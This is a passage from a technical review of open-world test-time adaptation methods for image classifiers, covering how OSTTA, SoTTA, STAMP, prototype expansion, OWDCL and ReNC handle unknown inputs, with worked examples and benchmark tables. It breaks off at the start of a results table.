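Li, Xu and colleagues report this failure in their own method in the appendix of *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*. They ran the method on CIFAR-10-C with no strong OOD inputs and allowed only thresholds between 0.4 and 1.0. That minimum would have solved the problem in the five-image example, where every score is below 0.4. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy still fell from 85.25% without the detector to 78.63% with it, so many corrupted images of known classes must score above 0.4. TTAC lost even more accuracy with the same detector, falling from 86.36% to 78.45%. Li and colleagues call it an open question how to resist strong OOD inputs without losing accuracy on streams that have none.

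Streams with a few unknown inputs are an intermediate case. Li and colleagues varied the number of strong OOD images per weak one from 0.2 to 1.0 and concluded that the method isn't sensitive to the ratio. Their results support this for random noise, handwritten digits, house numbers and Tiny ImageNet, where the harmonic mean varied by less than two points. With CIFAR-100-C, however, it was 79.0% at a ratio of 1.0, 77.0% at 0.4 and 69.2% at 0.2. Each of the harmonic mean's two parts covers only one group, so changing the mix alone wouldn't affect it. The drop must come from a worse threshold, worse adaptation or both.

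Adding one unknown image to the five known ones gives the same ratio of 0.2. If the unknown image is a house number that scores 0.60, the best cut isolates it and accepts all five known images. If it is a CIFAR-100 photograph that scores 0.38, cutting just below it leaves a sum of 0.0050, while cutting between 0.20 and 0.25 leaves 0.0045. The rule then rejects the unknown image along with two known ones, because a rare group forms its own hump only when its scores are far from the rest.

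### A Gaussian mixture

Gao and colleagues also start from two humps, but they estimate how likely each image is to belong to either one. Their method, UniEnt, measures the similarity between an image's features and the nearest source prototype, using the frozen source model. It rescales the similarities in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A high value $S(x)$ therefore means "known". It then fits a mixture of two normal distributions to these values. If $w$ is the estimated share of known images and the first component is the one with the higher mean, the probability that an image is known is

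$$\pi(x) = \frac{w\,\mathcal{N}(S(x);\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{w\,\mathcal{N}(S(x);\mu_1,\sigma_1^2) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{N}(S(x);\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}$$

UniEnt treats an image as known if $\pi(x)$ is at least 0.5, and trains the two groups in opposite directions.

If the components have means of 0.7 and 0.3, standard deviations of 0.1 and equal weights, the boundary is at 0.5. With five known images for every unknown one, it moves to 0.46, because an image with an ambiguous score is then more likely to be known. The sum of variances does not correct for group size in this way.

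An image with a value of 0.52 has a 69% chance of being known in the equal case, but UniEnt trains on it as if it were certainly known. UniEnt+ uses the probability as a weight, so this image counts 69% as known and 31% as unknown. With Tent as the base method, the soft weights improved detection modestly, raising AUROC from 92.3% to 93.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 89.3% to 91.4% on CIFAR-100-C. Accuracy fell by 0.3 and 0.5 points, respectively, and OSCR barely changed.

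A two-component mixture will also split a batch that contains only known images, and rescaling makes this harder to prevent. The five known images in the earlier example have similarities from 0.90 down to 0.70, which rescale to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The least typical known image then gets the same value as random noise would in a mixed batch, and an absolute limit like the 0.4 floor can't protect it.

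Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, object to the mixture for a different reason. They plotted the scores of CIFAR-10-C images alongside the scores of noise and house-number images, and neither group had the symmetric shape of a normal distribution. They returned to Li and colleagues' method of choosing the cutoff that minimizes the spread of scores within each group, which they describe as a clustering task.

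The objection is right about the shapes, but the least-spread cut also has trouble with lopsided groups, because squared distances penalise a long tail even when the rule doesn't assume a normal distribution. Suppose five known images score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.45, where the last is a dog in unusually thick fog, and three unknown images score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. If the cut falls between the known and unknown images, the variances of the two groups sum to 0.0235. If it falls between 0.16 and 0.45, they sum to 0.0172. The rule chooses the lower sum and therefore rejects the foggy dog.

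### A threshold for each class

One threshold for all classes assumes that known classes have similar scores. Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, use the energy score $E(x)$ and give each class $c$ its own threshold, based on the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of its energies:

$$\tau_c = \mu_c + \beta\sigma_c, \qquad w_c(x) = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{E(x)-\mu_c}{\sigma_c+\epsilon}\right)$$

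The predicted class determines which threshold applies, and $w_c$ sets how much the image counts in training. Suppose dogs have a mean energy of −8 and trucks have a mean of −5, both with a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the thresholds are −7 and −4. An image with an energy of −6 looks unknown if the predicted class is dog, but ordinary if it is truck. With $\gamma = 1$, its weight is 0.14 as a dog and 2.7 as a truck.

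Rafi and colleagues prefer weighting images to excluding them because they think some unknown images help adaptation. The foggy pickups are one reason to believe this, at least for normalisation statistics. But energy doesn't measure how much an image helps. A house number with unusually low energy for "truck" gets a large weight, and the exponential sets no upper limit on that weight.

Unknown images can also loosen the threshold if the system estimates $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ from the stream. Suppose half of the images that the model classifies as trucks are house numbers with a mean energy of −3 and the same spread. The combined mean is then −4 and the standard deviation 1.41, which moves the threshold from −4 to −2.59. The share of house numbers that pass rises from 16% to 66%.

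In the ablation on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C, the per-class thresholds alone raised accuracy from 64.2% to 82.3% and AUROC from 61.3% to 79.9%. OSCR on CIFAR-10-C is reported as 88.7% with equal numbers of known and unknown images, but about 63% at every other ratio tested. The lower figures look like results for CIFAR-100-C, where the method scored 62.5% at equal numbers. Because of this inconsistency, the paper is better evidence that per-class thresholds help than of how much they help.

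### Confidence that has not fallen

Each of these thresholds asks whether an image looks unknown. A filter can also ask whether the model's own prediction deserves trust, which should exclude misclassified images of known classes too. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, do this by comparing the adapting model with a frozen copy of the original. Later papers call the method OSTTA. Let $c_o$ be the class that the original model predicts. An image takes part in entropy minimisation only if

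$$p^{\text{adapted}}_{c_o}(x) \ge p^{\text{original}}_{c_o}(x)$$

If the original model gives an image a 60% probability of being a truck, the method learns from the image when the adapted model raises that probability to 75% and discards it when the adapted model lowers it to 45%.

An image's confidence can fall even though entropy minimisation pushes every image's confidence up, because all images share the network's weights and each image's probabilities also respond to the updates from the others. Lee, Das and colleagues found that correctly classified images with the same predicted label had similar gradients, while the gradients of misclassified images pointed in other directions. The updates from the correct majority therefore tend to outweigh those from the misclassified images and lower their confidence. The "wisdom of crowds" in the paper's title refers to this effect.

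To test the idea, they ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 50 rounds of all 15 corruptions without resetting the model. The change in confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 58.3% for the confidence itself. In a similar run with SVHN-C in the stream, the change separated correctly classified known images from unknown ones with an AUROC of 83.5%, compared with 50.8% for MSP. Tent has broken down by that point, so its current confidence is expected to perform poorly, and the comparison is weaker evidence about a model that still works well.

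After 50 rounds with SVHN-C making up half of every batch, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 85.2%, and the filter reduced it to 15.8%. But updating only the normalisation statistics, with no gradient steps, gave 15.7%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 42.6% with the filter and 42.7% with statistics alone. In the long run, the filter prevented the damage, but the gradient steps gave almost no benefit over updating the statistics alone.

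After a single round it did better, with 14.9% against 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 39.6% against 42.7% on CIFAR-100-C. The long-run pattern also appeared when the task was to label every pixel of road scenes. After ten rounds, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 33.1% for Tent and 44.7% for both Tent with the filter and a method that only adjusts the statistics.

The filter fails when the combined updates from the samples push the model toward wrong predictions. Adding it to SWR, which updates all of the network's parameters, reduced the 50-round error on CIFAR-10-C only from 90.6% to 72.6%. The filter also discards many images that adaptation has corrected. If the original model classified a foggy image of a dog as a cat and the adapted model correctly classifies it as a dog, the probability of "cat" has fallen, so the filter excludes the image.

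A strong OOD input, such as a pickup that the original model calls a truck, would pass. Learning from real trucks raises the probability of "truck" for anything with similar features, including the pickup. Random noise might also pass if its images are similar enough that learning from some raises the model's confidence on others. Before the first update, the two models have identical weights. If they also normalise in the same way, the two probabilities are equal and every input passes.

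### A memory of confident images

*SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trains on a memory of 64 images instead of the incoming batch. An image can enter the memory only if its highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold $C_0$. When the memory is full, the new image replaces a random one from the class with the most images, even if it belongs to that class itself, so a frequent class can't keep growing.

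Gong and colleagues based both conditions on patterns in the predictions for CIFAR-10-C and several kinds of strong OOD input. Predictions for unknown inputs had lower confidence than those for known ones, and the gap grew with distance from the known data. They were also concentrated in a few classes, especially for random noise. Images altered to mislead the model were an exception.

Balancing the memory by class can also limit how much noise it holds. Once the memory is balanced, each of the ten classes has six or seven of the 64 places. If the model classifies all random noise as "frog", even with complete confidence, noise can fill at most seven places, or 11% of the memory, although it makes up half of the stream.

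SoTTA also computes the normalisation statistics from the memory and blends them into a running average. The filter therefore keeps rejected samples out of these statistics as well as the loss.

Some unknown images will still get in, so the method makes each update less sensitive to them. It first moves the parameters $\Theta$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the entropy loss $E$ fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters:

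$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\Theta)}{\|\nabla E(\Theta)\|}, \qquad \Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \eta\,\nabla E(\Theta + \epsilon)$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation favours parameters around which the loss changes little. In a stream with 10,000 noise images, ordinary entropy minimisation quickly shrank the gradients from the noise images, a sign that the model was fitting them. With the sharpness-aware version, those gradients stayed large and accuracy on the known images improved.

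With random noise in the stream, SoTTA classified 80.0% of the known CIFAR-10-C images correctly, 22.3 points above the unadapted model and 6.4 above the best competing method. Without unknown inputs, it reached 82.2%, close to the best competitor's 82.4%. The two-group threshold reduced accuracy far more on a clean stream, but the two losses aren't comparable because SoTTA's filter only decides which samples to learn from. If it wrongly excludes an image of a dog, the model has one fewer training image but still classifies the dog. Li and colleagues also use their threshold to reject inputs, so a wrongly excluded dog counts as an error.

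Gong and colleagues measured accuracy only on known images, so those figures don't show whether SoTTA can reject unknown images. They acknowledge that unknown images can enter the memory if they resemble known ones. For example, a pickup that the model classifies as a truck with 99% confidence could easily enter it.

### Low entropy and a stable label

*STAMP* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) also trains from a memory but has stricter rules for adding images to it. It averages the model's predictions over several altered views of an image, and stores the image only if the average has entropy below a threshold and its most likely class matches the frozen source model's prediction. When the memory is full, STAMP removes an image from the class used most often in recent training.

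Averaging predictions across views of an image helps when the model labels the views confidently but inconsistently. If one view of a house number gets 90% for "truck" and 10% for "ship" and another view gets the reverse, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. A rule that accepts only predictions with entropy below 0.5 would accept either view alone but reject the average.

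The images in the memory don't count equally. With $H_i$ as the entropy of image $i$, STAMP minimises a weighted mean:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \quad w_i = e^{-H_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial H_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,(1 + L - H_i)$$

The derivative on the right includes the effect of $H_i$ on its own weight, as in STAMP's updates. It turns negative when $H_i$ exceeds $1 + L$. For two images with entropies of 0.2 and 2.0, $L$ is 0.46, and the derivatives are 1.08 and −0.08. A training step therefore makes the first prediction more confident and the second slightly less confident. A stored image's entropy can rise above $1 + L$ as the model changes, and the loss then partly undoes the effect of admitting a doubtful image.

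Yu and colleagues tested STAMP on CIFAR-10-C with four sources of unknown inputs: random noise, house numbers, scenes and Tiny ImageNet. The last three were corrupted in the same way as the known images. STAMP averaged 81.6% accuracy and 80.9% AUROC, compared with 79.1% and 68.8% for SoTTA. The difference was greatest for random noise, where AUROC was 83.2% for STAMP, 51.7% for SoTTA and 70.4% for the unadapted model. SoTTA had therefore kept noise from harming its classifications but lost nearly all ability to detect it.

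Because STAMP learns only from images whose label matches the source model's, it learns from those that needed adaptation least. The source model classified only 57.3% of the known images correctly and STAMP classified 81.6%, so STAMP must have corrected the source model's label for at least 24.3% of them. None of those images could enter the memory, because the two labels disagree.

A strong OOD input passes if the source model and the adapted model give it the same label and altering the image doesn't change that label. For example, a clear image of a pickup would pass as "truck". The source model isn't necessarily good at recognising unknown images just because it has never learned from them.

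### A second filter

UniEnt uses the frozen source model to separate known images from unknown ones. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) shows that this can fail when the source model has not been trained on the corruption. On CIFAR-100-C, with corrupted textures as the unknown data, UniEnt put more than half of the known images in the unknown group and raised their entropy.

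Using the adapting model as the filter has the opposite problem. It sorted well for the first 300 batches, which covered three corruptions, but then its errors accumulated. Once it gives a known image low confidence, the update lowers that confidence further. Filtering with a running average of the adapting model's weights (an exponential moving average) was stable but slow to respond to each new corruption. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at every batch, half of its value still comes from before the last 69 batches, and the corruption changes every 100 batches.

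Primary-auxiliary filtering uses both models. An image looks known to a model if its entropy is below $\tau = 0.4 \log C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, which is 0.92 for ten classes. The adapting model decides first:

- If the image looks known to the adapting model, the system minimises its entropy with weight $e^{\tau - H_{\text{avg}}}$, where $H_{\text{avg}}$ is its entropy under the averaged model.
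- If it looks unknown to both models, the system raises its entropy.
- If it looks unknown to the adapting model but known to the averaged one, the system leaves it out of training.

The averaged model can therefore block an update only when the adapting model classifies the image as unknown, and otherwise only changes the weight. Lee, Lee and Lee chose this rule because requiring both models to agree that an image is known made training too cautious.

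Entropy lies between 0 and $\log C$, so the weight lies between $C^{-0.6}$ and $C^{0.4}$. For ten classes, that range is 0.25 to 2.5, so an unknown image that gets past the adapting model counts at least a quarter as much as an image at the threshold, however uncertain the averaged model is. With 100 classes, the minimum is 0.06, so the second filter is stricter.

Lee, Lee and Lee compared several of these methods on the same streams. The table gives AUROC and known-class accuracy without rejection. Their own method also predicts by combining the outputs of the source, adapting and averaged models, so its lead doesn't come from filtering alone.

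| Method | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy with SVHN-C | AUROC, SVHN-C | AUROC, textures | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy with SVHN-C | AUROC, SVHN-C | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 53.3 | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| OSTTA | 84.1 | 72.0 | 66.8 | 60.2 | 75.7 | 66.4 |
| SoTTA | 69.5 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 57.3 |
| STAMP | 83.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 92.6 | 39.8 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.0 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 58.7 | 91.0 | 74.6 |
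| Primary-auxiliary filtering | 87.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 62.6 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C, OSTTA and STAMP classified better than the unadapted model but detected unknown images less well. OSTTA, SoTTA and STAMP, which only leave doubtful images out of training, all had lower AUROC than the unadapted model, while the two methods that also raise the entropy of suspected unknown images had higher AUROC. An unknown image's score still changes when the image is left out of training, because the model is updated on other images.

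On CIFAR-100-C, STAMP's ability to detect unknown inputs varied widely with the type of input. Its AUROC was 92.6% for house numbers but only 39.8% for textures, which means that textures looked more familiar than known images more often than not. A filter that keeps low-entropy samples would readily admit such textures.

These results come from the paper that proposed one of the methods, and the competing methods may do better in other tests. With SVHN-C as the unknown data for CIFAR-10-C, SoTTA's AUROC was 46.9% here but 72.8% in the test by Yu and colleagues, which used a much less accurate source model (57.3% against 81.7%).

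Primary-auxiliary filtering can also let unknown classes through. The averaged model is built from earlier versions of the adapting model, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. If both classify a pickup as a truck with an entropy of 0.1, the image passes the first filter and the second raises its weight to 2.3. The method's AUROC was lowest when the unknown classes came from Tiny ImageNet, which are ordinary objects like the known ones, at 90.6% for CIFAR-10-C and 84.2% for CIFAR-100-C.

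## Giving unknown inputs their own prototypes

Leaving an image of a house number out of training stops the model from learning to label it a truck, but doesn't move the image's features away from those of real trucks. Li and colleagues therefore train on unknown inputs as well. Their 2023 method, prototype expansion, gives these inputs their own prototypes, so the loss can pull them towards those prototypes instead of a known class.

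### The algorithm

Before deployment, the developers compute a prototype for each known class by averaging the features of its training images. They also store the mean and covariance of all the source features. The set of added prototypes, $P_n$, starts empty. Each batch then goes through five steps:

1. The system scores every image against the set of known prototypes, $P_s$, and rejects those above the two-group threshold. Every other image gets the class of its nearest prototype. These answers are final.
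2. It computes an extended score, $\tilde{s}(x) = 1 - \max_{p \in P_s \cup P_n} \langle p, z \rangle$, and a second threshold in the same way.
3. An image above the second threshold resembles neither a known class nor an earlier unknown image, so its feature vector becomes a new prototype. The system adds these one after another to avoid storing several that are nearly the same.
4. Once there are more than 100 added prototypes, the oldest ones drop out. The network keeps changing, so a vector from many batches ago no longer matches the features that the same image would get now.
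5. The system takes a gradient step on a clustering loss and an alignment loss.

Step 3 adapts DP-means, a clustering algorithm that opens a new cluster whenever a point is farther than a preset distance from every existing centre. Step 3 uses the second threshold instead of that preset distance.

For the clustering loss, each image gets the most similar prototype as its pseudo-label, whether known or added. If that is the prototype of known class $\hat{y}$, the loss is the one described earlier, a softmax over the known prototypes. If it is an added prototype $u$, the loss is

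$$L_u = -\log \frac{e^{\langle u, z\rangle/\delta}}{e^{\langle u, z\rangle/\delta} + \sum_{p \in P_s} e^{\langle p, z\rangle/\delta}}$$

Lowering $L_u$ moves the image towards $u$ and away from all the known classes. The other added prototypes don't appear in the formula, so a 3 and a 7 can have separate prototypes without the loss pushing them apart. That suits a system with a single reject class. The loss for known images also leaves out the added prototypes, so it doesn't directly push a dog away from the house numbers.

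The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the source and target features, with the target statistics estimated only from accepted images:

$$L = L_{PC} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu_s, \Sigma_s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\right)$$

$L_{PC}$ is the clustering loss, and $\lambda$ is 1 for the CIFAR tests and 0.4 for ImageNet-C.

The score in step 1 uses only the known prototypes. The added ones can therefore improve later answers only by changing the network.

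### One house number, two batches

Suppose a CIFAR-10 model receives its first image of a house number, which has similarity 0.3 to "truck" and 0.2 to each of the nine other classes. The image's score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the first threshold is 0.4, the system rejects the image. No prototypes have been added yet, so the extended score is also 0.7. If the second threshold is 0.5, the house number becomes a prototype.

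The image now has similarity 1 to its own prototype. With $\delta = 0.1$, the fraction inside $L_u$ is 0.996, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that similarity has size 0.04. If the model had trained on this image as a truck, its size would have been 7.7, almost 200 times as large. So in the first batch, the new prototype does little except keep the image out of the truck cluster.

In the next batch a second house number arrives, with similarity 0.4 to "truck", 0.2 to the other classes and 0.6 to the stored prototype. Its score of 0.6 is above the first threshold, so the system rejects it. Its extended score is 0.4, so it doesn't become another prototype. The stored prototype is its nearest match and serves as its pseudo-label. The fraction is now 0.77, and the derivatives are −2.3 for the stored prototype and +1.0 for "truck". A gradient step makes house numbers more like the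 first one and less like trucks. If it lowers the similarity of later house numbers to "truck" from 0.4 to 0.3, their score rises to 0.7, further from the scores of known images.

The same mechanism can also train the model wrongly on a known class. Suppose an image of a dog in thick fog scores above both thresholds and becomes a prototype. The next image of a foggy dog has similarity 0.75 to "dog" and 0.85 to that prototype. The system accepts the image and correctly classifies it as "dog", but uses the prototype as its pseudo-label, so the training step pushes the image away from "dog".

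### Results

The table gives the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and rejection accuracy for prototype expansion, with the best competing method's score in brackets. Wrongly rejected known images count as errors in all results in this section. VisDA-C has 12 object classes, with computer-generated training images and real test images.

| Known images | Noise | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
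| CIFAR-10-C | 91.6 (85.1) | 90.3 (84.8) | 86.4 (86.3) |
| CIFAR-100-C | 71.7 (67.6) | 54.7 (52.6) | 65.3 (62.3) |
| ImageNet-C | 58.6 (63.8) | 54.9 (43.6) | 55.4 (47.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 58.8 (58.4) | 58.6 (57.6) | 58.6 (52.4) |
| VisDA-C | 78.0 (76.6) | 75.3 (65.1) | 69.4 (69.7) |

On CIFAR-10-C, the method also scored highest when the unknown images resembled the known ones. It reached 77.7% when the unknown images came from Tiny ImageNet and 79.0% when they came from CIFAR-100-C, while updating the normalisation statistics reached 74.4% in both cases.

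Prototype expansion scored 58.6% on ImageNet-C with noise, below SHOT's 63.8%. Both methods rejected all of the noise, but so did the unadapted model, so the added prototypes could not improve rejection. The gap came entirely from known-class accuracy, which was 46.8% for SHOT and 41.4% for prototype expansion.

With house numbers in the CIFAR-10-C stream, prototype expansion and updated statistics scored nearly the same overall. Prototype expansion classified more known images correctly (85.0% against 79.2%) but rejected fewer house numbers (87.9% against 94.7%). Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to get a known image wrong or to accept an unknown one.

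Prototype expansion did worse than no adaptation on a vision transformer when the unknown inputs were handwritten digits. Li and colleagues measured a harmonic mean of 69.2%, compared with 88.8% for the unadapted transformer, and both known-class accuracy and rejection accuracy fell. TTAC, which also aligns feature distributions, scored 63.6%, while Tent scored 89.5%. Alignment is a plausible cause, although the comparison doesn't isolate it. With the other four kinds of unknown input, prototype expansion improved on the unadapted transformer by 3.5 to 8.6 points.

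### Where the gain comes from

Li and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10-C. The last row comes from their main comparison.

| Parts in use | Noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 81.4 | 71.5 | 61.7 |
| Detector, clustering on known prototypes | 76.1 | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| Detector, clustering with added prototypes | 81.4 | 77.4 | 63.2 |
| Detector, alignment | 80.1 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
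| All parts | 91.6 | 86.4 | 79.0 |
| Detector, updated normalisation statistics | 85.1 | 86.3 | 74.4 |

With house numbers, alignment alone gained 11.3 points over the detector, and clustering with added prototypes gained 5.9. Alignment mainly improved known-class accuracy, from 60.9% to 78.1%, and raised rejection accuracy by only 1.6 points. The prototypes mainly improved rejection accuracy, from 86.4% to 95.0%, and raised known-class accuracy by 4.4 points. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100-C, except that alignment helped rejection about as much as the prototypes did. Most of the gain on these two streams therefore comes from undoing the corruption, which has little to do with unknown classes.

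With noise, by contrast, neither part improved the harmonic mean by itself, but together they added 10.2 points. Alignment alone cut rejection accuracy from 100% to 88.8%, and adding prototype clustering brought it back to 98.6% while known-class accuracy rose from 72.9% to 85.5%. These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation that the added prototypes attract the unknown images, so fewer of them enter the target statistics and alignment works from a better estimate.

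The ablation lacks two comparisons. The first is alignment combined with clustering on known prototypes only, which would show how much of the difference between alignment and the full method is due to the added prototypes and how much to clustering in general. The second is a version of the method that starts from updated normalisation statistics. Updating those statistics alone did at least as well as alignment alone on all three streams, and with house numbers it came within 0.2 points of the full method. An engineer who already updates the statistics would see a much smaller gain than the 14.9 points between the first row and the full method.

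For three-dimensional shapes, Li and colleagues changed the score so that the added prototypes take part in the decision itself. Let $a$ be the highest similarity to a known prototype and $b$ the average similarity to a group of the nearest added prototypes. The score is

$$s = (1 - a)\,\frac{a}{a+b} + b\,\frac{b}{a+b}$$

A shape with $a = 0.6$ scores 0.35 if $b = 0.2$ and 0.63 if $b = 0.8$. A shape looks more unknown when it resembles shapes the system has already rejected. Each rejected shape also moves its nearest added prototype slightly towards itself. On ModelNet40-C, a set of corrupted point clouds of objects, this version reached a harmonic mean of 79.5% with noise and 71.1% with digits converted to three dimensions. SHOT came second with 70.3% and 69.1%.

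### When a whole class starts out as unknown

*Open-World Test-Time Training* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem like that of the foggy dog that becomes a prototype, but affecting entire classes. In the first batches, corruption can leave the features of some known classes so poor that the detector classifies them as strong OOD. Those classes then get no useful training, and their accuracy declines further as adaptation continues.

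Their extension of the 2023 method, OWDCL, adds contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two versions of the same image similar features. The second version is a flipped and slightly rotated copy. Su, Wang and colleagues advise against changing the contrast or adding noise, because the corrupted images may already have such changes. With features $v_i$ for an image and $v_i'$ for its copy, both scaled to length 1, the standard form of the loss is

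$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot v_i'/\gamma}}{e^{v_i \cdot v_i'/\gamma} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{v_k \cdot v_i'/\gamma}}$$

where $k$ runs over the other images in the batch and $\gamma$ is a temperature. This loss needs neither a pseudo-label nor a decision about whether the image is known. A dog that the detector has wrongly rejected still helps the network find stable features for dogs.

But the loss also pushes apart every pair of different images, including two dogs. In a batch of 256 with half of the images known and ten equally common classes, each dog image is pushed away from about twelve others. A second contrastive loss counteracts this by averaging the features of all the images and copies in the batch with the same predicted class, then moving the average towards that class's source prototype and away from the others. On ImageNet-C, Su, Wang and colleagues reduce the weight of the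 image-level loss to a tenth after the twentieth batch to avoid overfitting, which fits its purpose of helping at the start.

OWDCL scored higher than the 2023 method in all 13 tests on the corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet collections. The gain in harmonic mean was smallest on ImageNet-C with noise (0.6 points), where OWDCL still trailed SHOT (59.1% against 63.8%). It was largest on CIFAR-10-C with Tiny ImageNet (3.5 points), where known-class accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.6% and rejection accuracy from 84.7% to 86.3%. Known-class accuracy should rise more than rejection accuracy if OWDCL recovers wrongly rejected classes, but an average over classes can't show whether a few classes recovered or all improved a little.

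In the ablation with noise, the image-level loss alone raised the harmonic mean from 91.6% to 92.8%, and the class-level loss alone raised it to 92.9%. Using both raised it only to 93.1%, so their gains largely overlap.

The comparison with the 2023 method is also less controlled than it looks. The figures for the older methods match those of Li and colleagues to the second decimal, so they probably come from the original runs. But OWDCL's stated learning rates for the CIFAR tests are ten times those Li and colleagues used, so some of its lead of one to four points could come from the larger steps.

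### Neural collapse and prototypes without source data

Prototype expansion and OWDCL both need class means from the source data, and many developers receive only the trained network. ReNC, which Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, takes its prototypes from the weights of the classifier's last layer. The justification is neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network already classifies all its training images correctly. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, list four properties, of which ReNC relies mainly on three:

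- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly around their common centre $c_G$. For $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of them, measured from that centre, is $-1/(K-1)$. Three classes sit at angles of 120 degrees and ten classes at about 96.
- The weight vector of each class in the last layer lines up with the mean of that class.

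If the third property holds, the weight vector $w_j$ can replace the class mean $c_j$ in any score based on cosine similarity. Lin and colleagues state this as

$$\frac{c_j}{\|c_j\|} = \frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|}$$

and need two assumptions for it. The source model must have collapsed, and the offsets $b_j$ in the last layer must be negligible. Their measurements support the second assumption well, since the offsets were at most 1.5% of the part of the logit that comes from the weights.

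The first assumption holds much better for some models than for others. Lin and colleagues compared the inner products between weights and class means with the pattern that full collapse would produce, after scaling both to the same size. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1.41 means no relation. The scores were 0.25 for CIFAR-10, 0.51 for VisDA, 0.62 for CIFAR-100 and 1.20 for ImageNet. Lin and colleagues describe all four models as collapsed, but the ImageNet score is closer to no relation than to a match.

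Results from unadapted models suggest that the choice of prototype matters in practice. Li and colleagues' detector, which used class means, rejected 99.97% of random noise on CIFAR-10-C and 100% on ImageNet-C. Lin and colleagues used classifier weights and rejected 99.96% on CIFAR-10-C but only 40.9% on ImageNet-C. Other differences between their set-ups may contribute, but the weights appear to be a good substitute for class means on CIFAR-10 and a poor one on ImageNet.

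The argument also has a gap, because collapse concerns class means measured from their common centre, whereas the score measures angles from the origin. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out that the weight vectors share a component that raises every logit equally and so changes no prediction. For example, two classes with weights $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ share the component $(3, 0)$. An image with features $(1, 0)$ gets two equal logits, so the classifier can't choose between the classes, but the image's cosine similarity to both weight vectors is 0.95, so the score makes it look very familiar. An image with features $(0, 1)$ is assigned to the first class with 88% probability, but its highest similarity is only 0.32, so it looks unknown. Hwang and colleagues remove the shared component and measure angles from a new origin. For CIFAR-100, this raised the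 share of artificial class examples that fell within a cone around their own class's direction from 47% to 99%. They developed the method for adaptation with known classes only, and ReNC doesn't use it.

### Letting the prototypes move

Even a perfect source prototype can be in the wrong place for foggy images. Chen and colleagues found that the features of misclassified images had drifted from the correct class's weight vector towards a wrong one, and that the gap grew as the corruption became more severe. Their method moves the features back. ReNC moves features and prototypes towards each other. Hu and colleagues also refine UAPA's known-class prototypes, using stored target features, and push unknown features away from those prototypes.

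ReNC first filters the batch with the two-group threshold. It then takes a gradient step on the accepted images that lowers their entropy, brings each one closer to its nearest prototype and spreads the average prediction over the classes. Finally, it updates each prototype:

$$c_j \leftarrow \kappa_j c_j + (1 - \kappa_j)\,\bar{c}_j, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \eta\, n_j / N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of accepted images, $n_j$ is the number of those images nearest to prototype $j$, $\bar{c}_j$ is their average feature vector, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ are constants. With $\rho = \eta = 1$ and 10 of 100 accepted images assigned to "dog", $\kappa$ is 0.91 and the prototype moves 9% of the way to the average feature vector of those 10 images. A class with no images in the batch keeps its prototype, which is essential for ImageNet because one batch can't cover all 1,000 classes.

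Unlike the 2023 method, ReNC doesn't store prototypes for unknown inputs, and its known prototypes can move towards those inputs. For example, house numbers that pass the filter as trucks pull the truck prototype towards themselves, so later house numbers pass more easily.

The term that spreads the predictions is the KL divergence of the average prediction from an equal share for every class, so it assumes that the accepted images are balanced across the classes. Suppose 60% of the accepted images are dogs and the rest are divided equally among the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. A model that labels all of them correctly with full confidence has a loss of 0.75, and it can reach zero only by shifting some probability away from "dog". On ImageNet, 32 accepted images can belong to at most 32 of the 1,000 classes, so fully confident predictions always leave a loss of at least 3.4. Lin and colleagues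 found that results changed little on most benchmarks when they varied the weight of this term, so its effect may be weak in practice. But CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C have equally large classes, so tests on them don't measure the term's effect when most images belong to one class.

### ReNC's results

For comparison, Lin and colleagues reran the 2023 method under ReNC's restrictions, using classifier weights as prototypes and no alignment. The table gives harmonic means. The last column repeats Li and colleagues' published figures, which they obtained with source statistics available.

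| Known images | Unknown images | No adaptation | 2023 method, rerun | ReNC | 2023 method, as published |
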